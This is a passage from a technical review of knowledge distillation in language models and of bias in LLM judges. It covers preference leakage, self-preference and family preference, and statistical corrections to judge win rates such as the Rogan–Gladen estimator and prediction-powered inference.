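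Smaller students stayed farther below their teacher. In all 27 combinations of training route, student size and benchmark, students also solved fewer problems in a typical single attempt after distillation than they had in up to 48 attempts before it. This second result is less striking than it sounds, because the students had many more chances at each problem before distillation.

The problems that improved provide better evidence of a limit to what the student learned. Problems it had never solved before distillation accounted for at most an eighth of the gain, so training mostly helped it solve more often the problems it could already solve occasionally. One exception was the 4B student in thinking mode, which solved 40% of the AIME 2026 competition problems at least once before distillation and 70% afterward.

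Gan and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with a fixed limit. The share of problems that their 4B student solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts rose from 41.69% to 55.66%. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* allowed up to 1,024 attempts and found that the distilled model's advantage was clear up to about 64, then shrank as the undistilled model caught up. Both results fit the idea that distillation helps a student find solutions in fewer attempts. However, very large numbers of attempts may exaggerate what the undistilled model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. And for someone who asks a question only once, a student that succeeds often rather than rarely is more competent.

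In thinking mode, the smallest students also failed to learn when to stop. After distillation, the share of the 0.6B model's attempts that gave only wrong answers fell from 43.3% to 12.7%, but the share that gave no answer rose from 32.8% to 57.9%. Many of the unanswered attempts ran until they reached the length limit. Among the cut-off attempts that the researchers could check, 24.0% already contained the correct number in the working, compared with 3.7% expected by chance.

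This happened because the teacher would stop only at the end of a finished solution, and the small student rarely produced one. When a student did end its reasoning, the teacher usually gave stopping there a high probability too. In a typical response that ran to the limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) had described a similar failure, in which small models that copied long reasoning repeated themselves and kept reconsidering without ever giving an answer.

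### Stronger teachers and worse students

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately with two teachers. On seven maths benchmarks, the smaller teacher averaged 50.2% and the larger one 65.4%, but the student reached 28.1% with the smaller teacher and 26.7% with the larger. When the student had already been trained for chat, it did better with the larger teacher, by about one point on average across four competitions.

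These differences are small, and the paper's account of the failure is inconsistent. The text says the larger teacher's student was stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but the results table lists scores between 9.4% and 13.5%. The experiment is better evidence that a teacher scoring 15 points higher can provide no extra benefit than that it does serious harm.

The proposed explanation is that a distant teacher's scores stop tracking correctness. The researchers found that the larger teacher favoured the student's wrong answers more than its correct ones, so training pushed the student towards its own mistakes. Gan and colleagues explain that a correct answer in unfamiliar wording can get a low score, while a wrong answer full of familiar phrases can get a high one. When they discarded the answers for which the teacher's score contradicted the result, their 4B student's average rose from 40.68% to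 45.88%.

Some of the teacher's corrections are purely stylistic. Armandpour and colleagues give the example of a teacher that prefers "four" where the student writes "4". On-policy distillation treats this like any other disagreement, so the student uses some of its training to learn style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that training on a stronger model's polished solutions could leave a small model worse at maths than training on its own solutions, even though the polished ones got higher quality scores.

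Nearly all of this evidence comes from reasoning problems, mostly mathematical, and doesn't measure whether anyone prefers the student's chat answers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested chat preference in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B on answers from several teachers to the same 100,000 prompts.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
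|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.20 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.09 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.93 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.50 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.52 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.63 | 4.8 |

GPT-4 was the worst teacher. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge penalized GPT-4's shorter answers, but its student still scored far below the others with length control, so length probably doesn't fully explain the result. The student may also have learned as much as the others but picked up a style that the judge rated lower.

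Xu and colleagues also found Gemma-2-9B to be a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B, whereas Gu and colleagues found the 27B model better for teaching Gemma-2-2B. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues trained their student to copy the teacher's prose, while Gu and colleagues trained theirs on the teacher's preferences.

### What still holds in 2026?

The claim that imitation improves style but not problem-solving no longer holds in general. Students trained on reasoning traces get better at problems with checkable answers, and on-policy distillation can nearly double a small model's maths score. *Imprinting* (October 2026) still cites the 2023 study, but for the weaker claim that imitating a teacher's outputs does not necessarily recover its capabilities.

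Other findings have held up better. A student's size and base model still limit what it can learn, and distillation for a narrow task is still easier than copying a teacher's full range of abilities. The finding about factual knowledge has been tested less, because most of the newer experiments measure mathematics. A student can learn to check its arithmetic from a few thousand examples, but checking won't give it the date of a treaty it has never seen in training. The warning about raters also still applies, because the newer training methods don't help a non-expert notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

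### How can an evaluation separate style from substance?

A developer can pair each judged prompt with one on the same subject that has a checkable answer. For example, one prompt might be to explain compound interest to a first-time saver, and the other to calculate what £500 is worth after three years at 4% (£562.43). If the student ties with its teacher on the explanations but gets many more of the sums wrong, the judge is probably rewarding presentation. Keeping the subject the same makes this a fairer comparison than the one between Arena-Hard and GSM8K, which is suggestive but compares technical requests with school maths.

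Tasks with checkable answers also need careful scoring. *Solving Without Stopping* separates whether a student gives an answer, whether the answer is right, and whether the student stops. Otherwise, a model that solves a problem but never commits to an answer looks the same as one that can't solve it. Changing a problem's wording or numbers is also a useful check, because fine-tuned maths models are often brittle when their inputs change, as Yang, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*.

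For open-ended prompts, a third model can rewrite both answers in one plain style before the judge sees them. Its instructions would set the layout and tone and rule out adding, removing or correcting any claim. If the student's win rate against its teacher were 48% with the original answers and 36% with the rewritten ones, the 12-point drop would be an estimate of how much the student's style had raised its win rate. Rewriting would also reduce any advantage the student gets from a judge that scores the teacher's style highly.

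The rewriting model may correct mistakes in the answers, which would help whichever of the compared models makes more of them. A developer can test for this by adding false statements to some answers and counting how many remain after the rewrite. The rewriting model can also cut useful detail, so the developer should also compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

Gudibande and colleagues recommended expert raters and harder prompts. An expert who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can divide it into separate claims and mark each as true, false or impossible to verify. The imitator's account of actor-critic methods would fail this check, however well organised it was. At ten minutes per answer, checking both models' answers to all 255 of the study's prompts would take 85 hours, but a random sample of 50 prompts would take about 17. Truthfulness benchmarks can automate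 some of this work for facts that have already been recorded.

The most direct test is to train a second copy of the student on text that has the teacher's style but comes from a weaker model, as Lippmann and Yang did with GPT-4o. A rubric like the one in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which scores how similar two models are in wording, tone and organisation, could confirm that both copies write like the teacher. If the judge scores both copies equally but only the one distilled from the teacher does better on problems with checkable answers, the judge's scores mostly measure style. If both copies improve on those problems, as Lippmann and Yang's did, the style is helping the student solve them.

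## Does a judge related to the teacher favour the student?

A student that has picked up its teacher's style may have an unfair advantage when the teacher or a closely related model judges the test. This bias, called preference leakage, occurs when a judge inflates the scores of a student trained on data from a model related to that judge. A judge can also show self-preference, favouring its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference, giving extra support to answers from other models in its family. All three biases can affect a claim that a student matches its teacher, but they don't all help the same model.

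### The leakage experiment

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each model answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, which produced three versions of each student. They started from the base models because the chat versions might already have been trained on some other model's text. The three teachers then judged the versions in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

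When GPT-4o and Gemini judged the same AlpacaEval answers from their two students, each favoured its own. The Mistral student taught by GPT-4o had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judged, but 36.8% when Gemini judged. If the judges were impartial, the two rates would be about the same.

The preference leakage score summarises this kind of disagreement. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student taught by model i. Then

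$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2},$$

where A is a student's average win rate from the two judges. In the AlpacaEval example, GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and Gemini's averages 54.05%. Each gets 9.15 points more than its average from its own teacher. Dividing 9.15 by each average gives 19.9% and 16.9%, and the mean of those is 18.4%.

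The same pair scored 28.7% on Arena-Hard, so its average over the two benchmarks is 23.6%. If a student's win rates under the two judges average 50%, a score of 23.6% means it wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. This conversion works only when the average win rate is near 50%. Win rates of 60% and 40% give a score of 20%, but 30% and 10%, which are also 20 points apart, give 31%.

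| The two judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

In the original experiment, every pair with a large score included Gemini. A later extension added pairs with Claude. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude were 10.4% and 11.7%, so Gemini cannot be the source of the whole effect.

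GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly disagreed about each other's students, but that doesn't prove that either judge is impartial. Both may favour the same kind of answer, in which case they would rate the two students alike and might still underrate a student that writes differently.

A high score doesn't prove unfairness, because two judges can reasonably apply different criteria. A judge that prefers short answers would presumably write short answers and teach its student to do the same. Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, to provide an independent reference. Measured against the majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3.

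The size of the score also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Rewriting them raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, but only lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The score seems reliably positive, at least for this pair. It stayed clearly above zero when the 500 Arena-Hard prompts were resampled, and was 32.1% in a Chinese version of the experiment.

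Smaller students tended to have higher scores, which is a problem for distillation because the student is usually small. Among Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. The pattern was less regular among Qwen-2.5 students, where the three-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%, and the two smaller ones scored about 31%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns features that recur throughout the training text, such as its format, and that a related judge rewards those features.

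### How close does the relationship have to be?

The generator and the judge don't have to be the same model. Li and colleagues tested several weaker links between the two, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Link between the training text and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the text | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote it, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
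| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote it, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the judge's family wrote it | 2.8% |

Second-hand text caused almost as much leakage as text from the judge itself. A developer who trains a student on a public dataset of unclear origin could therefore make it related to the judge without knowing. Mixing the teacher's text with human writing or with answers from many other models only partly helps. In Li and colleagues' tests, the leakage score fell roughly in line with the teacher's share, and they found no share small enough to be safe.

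The steep fall between series may be partly due to the choice of judges. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, which are older and weaker. A judge that often picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it would produce a low score even if it strongly favoured related students.

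The training method mattered as much as the relationship. Fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave the 23.6% score, but preference tuning gave only 5.2%. For preference tuning, the students first trained on human-written answers, then on the generator's choice between two answers to each prompt. They learned which answers the generator preferred without training on text it had written for the purpose. Putting four of the generator's answers in a student's prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%.

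The 5.2% figure is more relevant to Zephyr, because GPT-4 both rated its preference data and judged its answers. It may be too low, however, since that data included some of GPT-4's own answers.

### What does the judge respond to?

The judges don't seem able to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them which of two answers came from their student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's score is so far below 50% that it may have detected a real difference between the answers but linked it to the wrong model. The students' answers do differ, since a small text classifier trained on answers from the three students identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

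To find out which differences matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers before they were judged. Each rewrite removed one kind of feature without changing the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Without distinctive style | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
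| Without distinctive formatting | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Without distinctive wording | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or formatting roughly halved the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but left more than three quarters of it for the Llama and Gemini pair. Rewriting answers in a neutral style is therefore useful, but it doesn't necessarily make a related judge impartial. Each rewrite removed only one kind of feature, so the test doesn't show how much leakage would remain if all three were removed.

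Leakage also varied by question type. It was lowest on maths questions, which have definite answers, and higher on writing and programming. One sentence in the paper says leakage is greater on objective questions, but this contradicts the rest of its paragraph and is probably a mistake.

The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0 with those on Chatbot Arena. Three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT's answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The GPT-4 judge ranked itself one place higher than people did on Chatbot Arena. With about 40 models on the list, a shift of one place could easily be chance, and differences in the prompts could also explain it.

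### Judges and their own families

A student often belongs to the same model family as its teacher, so a judge from that family might favour it even without distillation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with models from four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, on 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench. For each prompt, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers.

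A judge's bias is better measured by comparing the win rates that different judges give the same answers. Subtracting the average win rate a judge gives other families from the one it gives its own confuses bias with quality. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other families 46.0% on average, but the other judges also gave Qwen's answers high win rates, so the 16-point difference may partly reflect better answers.

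| Family | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |

The corrected measure shows the same bias in Qwen's and Yi's judges, although the uncorrected measure makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. The uncorrected measure missed the bias in Yi's judge because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families. Across those families, the uncorrected measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

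The average corrected family bias was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. For comparison, Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten. The bias is also more than twice a three-point parity margin.

Adding two human annotators' verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect practically unchanged, so those verdicts didn't explain the bias. This is a fairly weak check, because the annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in only 266 of 400 pairs and could have missed smaller differences in quality. The size of the effect also depended on the choice of judges, and the average fell to 3.7 points without Qwen's judge.

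Familiarity may be the main reason for the bias. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each token in the opening of each answer. Judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens from their own family as to tokens from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make an answer both easier to predict and better. If familiarity is the cause, preference leakage should work the same way, because distillation trains the student to produce text to which its teacher assigns a high probability.

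The judges in this experiment were also very unstable. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts across the panel and 78.8% of those from Gemma's judge. Random error alone is unlikely to explain rates above 50%. If a judge independently picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its verdicts reverse with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Gemma's judge must have been influenced by the order, and its rate corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time.

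Each reversed pair counted as a tie, so it added nothing to the measured family preference. The family effect was 21.1 points on pairs with consistent verdicts, but this is not a better estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's more consistent judge has more influence.

### Perhaps the answers are better

A judge might prefer its own answers, or those of its students, because they are better. This is hard to test with open-ended prompts, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual and coding tasks with checkable answers. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time.

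The same model was much less reliable when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, preferring its own in 86% of these cases. Both results can hold because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose that, on 100 problems where only one of the two answers is right, the judge's own answer is right on 95 and wrong on five. If it chooses its own answer on 92 of the 95 and four of the five, then 92 of its 96 votes for itself are correct, but it has caught only one of its five mistakes.

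A distilled student may learn some of its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and the teacher is then a poor judge for finding them. Chen and colleagues didn't test students, but they found that judges caught more of their own errors when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, because it can't recognise the right one. A vote for its own wrong answer therefore isn't necessarily favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and counting only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the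 correction. Across reruns of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

Some judges, however, remained substantially biased. Gemma-2-9B's bias on AlpacaEval fell from 43.5 points to 22.9. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 22.3 to 11.9, but this was still more than remained in the smaller Qwen models, so choosing a more capable judge doesn't reliably solve the problem.

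Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for preference leakage. Guessing under uncertainty moves both students' win rates towards 50%, so it can't by itself make a judge favour its own student. In the AlpacaEval example, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student a win rate above 50%.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, then paired answers with nearly equal scores. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. At the extremes, LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers by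 30.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers by 22.9 points.

These figures depend on the two scoring models, GPT-5 and Gemini. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem to underrate its own answers even if its judgements were accurate. Still, we can't safely assume that a teacher acting as judge favours its own answers. Yang and colleagues also had the most biased judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

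*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in models from 2026 once it had removed differences in writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices without seeing who had made them. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for how good the choices were and how generously each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

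The judges did rate the same selections higher when they were labelled "your own selection" (an average of about 4.9 out of 7) than when they were labelled "another language model" (about 4.5), whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore keep model names out of a judge's prompt. The experiment is weak evidence against leakage, though, because it removed the features of writing that leakage depends on.

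### Which way does the bias push a parity claim?

How leakage affects a parity claim depends on which models the judge compares and which of them it is related to. If a student's own teacher judges it against a rival unrelated to the teacher, leakage favours the student. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gap between 62% and 38% combined the biases of two judges. If each judge contributed half of that gap, or 12 points, a student level with its rival would appear to win 62% of the time, and a student that deserved to win 40% of the time could appear to win 52%.

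Preference tuning would cause a smaller error. Half of the 5.2% score is a shift of 2.6 points, which would still be enough to turn a narrow loss into a draw.

When the student and teacher are each compared with a common baseline, a judge related to the teacher may favour both. Suppose a fair judge would give the teacher a win rate of 60% and the student 52%. The teacher then replaces this judge, with one of two sets of biases.

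| | Teacher | Student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Self-preference of 3 points, leakage of 9 | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
| Self-preference of 9 points, leakage of 3 | 69% | 55% | 14 points |

A judge's bias changes the measured gap between teacher and student only if it favours one more than the other. The gap stays correct if the judge inflates both scores equally, even by a lot, but a modest bias towards just one of them makes it wrong.

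Gu and colleagues' Gemma student nearly tied its Gemma teacher on Arena-Hard. Family preference can't explain that result, because the Llama judge was related to neither model. But it may have helped Llama-3.2-3B, which trailed its Gemma teacher by only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval. Awuni and colleagues measured the Llama judge's preference for its own family at 3.4 points, though on different models and prompts, so the true gap could plausibly have been twice as large.

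When the teacher judges its own answers against the student's, self-preference may favour the teacher while leakage favours the student. Both biases may also come from the same features of the answers, in which case they largely cancel. For example, if the teacher scores answers higher when they start with a summary, and the student has learned from the teacher to write one, both answers benefit.

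If a judge favours text that is familiar to it, a teacher should slightly prefer its own answers to its student's, because its own text should be at least as predictable to it as an imitation. This advantage should shrink as the student improves. There is some evidence that distillation makes students harder to tell from their teachers. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a small Llama judge unrelated to either model had to identify which answer a Qwen teacher had written. Counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, it was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards.

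A student trained on the teacher's ratings could gain the advantage instead, because it learns to write what the teacher scores highly, which the teacher itself was not trained to do. For example, a teacher that overvalues long lists might rate the student's answers above its own if the student has learned to write such lists.

The mitigation trial in *Preference Leakage* comes closest to direct evidence. It used pairs of answers that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge. An appendix describes the pairs as GPT-4's own answers against those of related students such as Vicuna and Alpaca, although the main text mentions only that one answer came from a student. Li and colleagues measured what they call error bias:

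$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{votes for the target when people preferred the other}}{\text{cases where people preferred the other}} - \frac{\text{votes for the other when people preferred the target}}{\text{cases where people preferred the target}}.$$

The error bias, with GPT-4 as the target, started at 17.8. A value near zero means that the judge's mistakes are balanced. If the appendix describes the pairs correctly, GPT-4 made more mistakes in its own favour than in its student's, so self-preference outweighed leakage.

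| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| One fixed correction to its scores | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

The most effective method needs a separate set of comparisons to estimate the correction. Paraphrasing didn't help here, although rewriting had reduced leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini in another test. The two tests used different judges and measured different things.

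Even if GPT-4 was judging itself against its students, the error bias of 17.8 may not be favouritism. GPT-4 was much better than Vicuna or Alpaca, so when people preferred a student's answer, they probably often preferred it only slightly. Suppose a fair judge makes mistakes on 5% of the cases where GPT-4 is clearly better and 25% of the close cases where the student is slightly better. Its error bias would be the difference, 20 points. A student that nearly matches its teacher would be a better test, because cases where the teacher is better and cases where the student is better would be about equally hard to judge.

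A judge distilled from the teacher may also favour the teacher's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained two Mistral-7B judges, one on GPT-4's verdicts and the other on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a good one. With one training set, the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose the good answer in 18.2% of pairs, compared with 26.9% for the other judge. The GPT-4-trained judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so it wasn't simply a worse judge. The difference suggests that a judge can inherit a preference for its teacher's answers, but both judges did so badly on the flawed answers that most of their errors must have another cause.

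For a particular student, a developer can measure whether the teacher favours it overall by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. If the teacher gives the student a win rate of 48% and two unrelated judges give it 41% and 43%, the teacher's figure is about six points higher than their average. Human verdicts on a sample of the same pairs would help to show whether the unrelated judges are more accurate. To separate leakage from self-preference, the developer could train a second copy of the student on an unrelated teacher's answers to the same prompts, and see which copy does better against the original teacher under each judge.

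A developer can also keep the final judge out of training. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes this for a system that ranks search results, where one judge guided training and the choice of settings, and another scored the outcome. For a chat model, the separation also has to cover the origins of the training data, because a judge with a different name from the teacher's offers little protection if an earlier model in the chain learned from that judge's answers.

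## How can judge error be measured and corrected?

Choosing a judge with no link to the teacher removes one source of bias, but every judge makes mistakes, and adding more prompts doesn't make those mistakes cancel out. If people judge a sample of the same pairs of answers, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong in each direction, then use those error rates to estimate the win rate people would have given.

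### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a judge and a group of people both compare a student's answers with its teacher's, and nobody declares a tie. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is how often it picks the student on prompts where people prefer the student. Its specificity, q₀, is how often it picks the teacher on prompts where people prefer the teacher. If people prefer the student on a share π of all prompts, the judge reports a win rate of

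$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0).$$

Here πq₁ is the judge's correct votes for the student, and (1 − π)(1 − q₀) is its mistaken ones. With π = 0.40, q₁ = 0.80 and q₀ = 0.70, a benchmark of 100 prompts comes out like this:

| | People prefer the student | People prefer the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the student | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Judge picks the teacher | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

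The judge reports a 50% win rate, apparent parity, for a student that people reject 60 to 40.

Half of this ten-point error would occur even with an impartial judge. A judge that was right 75% of the time, whichever model people preferred, would give the student a 45% win rate, because the teacher deserves to win more often and so more of the judge's mistakes favor the student. The other five points arise because this judge is more accurate when the student deserves to win than when the teacher does, which is what preference leakage would cause.

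Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true win rate. The judge in this example overstates true win rates below 60% and understates those above 60%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for π gives an estimate of the win rate that people would have awarded:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

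In the example, the corrected figure is (0.50 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, which matches the true figure. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies errors in the reported win rate. A one-point error becomes a two-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.5, and a ten-point error when J is 0.1.

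Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, treating people's votes as the truth. They estimated each judge's error rates from 10% of the votes and used the rest to check the corrected win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the raw win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero.

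The correction had a mixed effect on the ranking. Over 100 random splits of the data, Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never put the six models in the right order, while its corrected verdicts did so in 37% of splits. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts gave the right order in 86% of splits, but the correction reduced this to 46%, because error rates estimated from so few votes are noisy. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%.

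Real comparisons also include ties. The same method can handle them, but this requires estimating how often the judge gives each verdict (win, tie or loss) for each human verdict. Estimating these additional error rates takes more human verdicts.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

A developer who tests a new student model every week may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's mistakes depend only on which answer people prefer. If the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the answers, reusing the error rates can fail badly.

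Suppose the developer measured the judge on an unrelated student and found that q₁ and q₀ were both 0.75. For the distilled student the true values are still 0.80 and 0.70, so the judge reports 50%. The correction with the borrowed rates is (0.50 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.50, which still wrongly indicates parity but now appears to have been checked. If the borrowed rates were q₁ = 0.70 and q₀ = 0.80, the correction would give 0.60, a clear win for the student even though people prefer its opponent.

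*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a wrong-way result of this kind in real data. It compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The exam's answer key determined which answers were correct, so human disagreement played no part.

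Gemma's true accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but with Mistral Large as judge, the raw verdicts placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

When two models share the same error rates, q₀ cancels out of the difference, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Here, that is −12.7 divided by 0.382, or about −33. The reversal was already present in the raw verdicts, and the correction made it more than twice as large. It occurred because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

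Fiedler proposes checking two values before trusting a corrected comparison: J, measured separately for each model, and ΔJ, the difference between the models' J values. ΔJ should be close to zero if the same error rates are to be used for both models. Both checks clearly indicated a problem in biology, where J was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for ΔJ ran from −0.456 to −0.125.

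A shared correction can still be wrong when ΔJ is zero or its interval includes zero. On the maths questions, J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ just included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead of Qwen, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind. In the invented example above, J is 0.5 for the true rates and for both sets of borrowed ones, so ΔJ is zero, yet the correction is wrong by 10 or 20 points. Comparing q₁ and q₀ separately is safer, because a judge can lose specificity and gain the same amount of sensitivity without any change in J.

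A poor judge can still measure the gap between two models accurately. On the law questions, Mistral Large's J was below 0.2 for both models, yet its raw gap of 2.5 points was almost the same as the true gap of 2.6 because it overrated both models by similar amounts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them:

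$$\hat{\pi} = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

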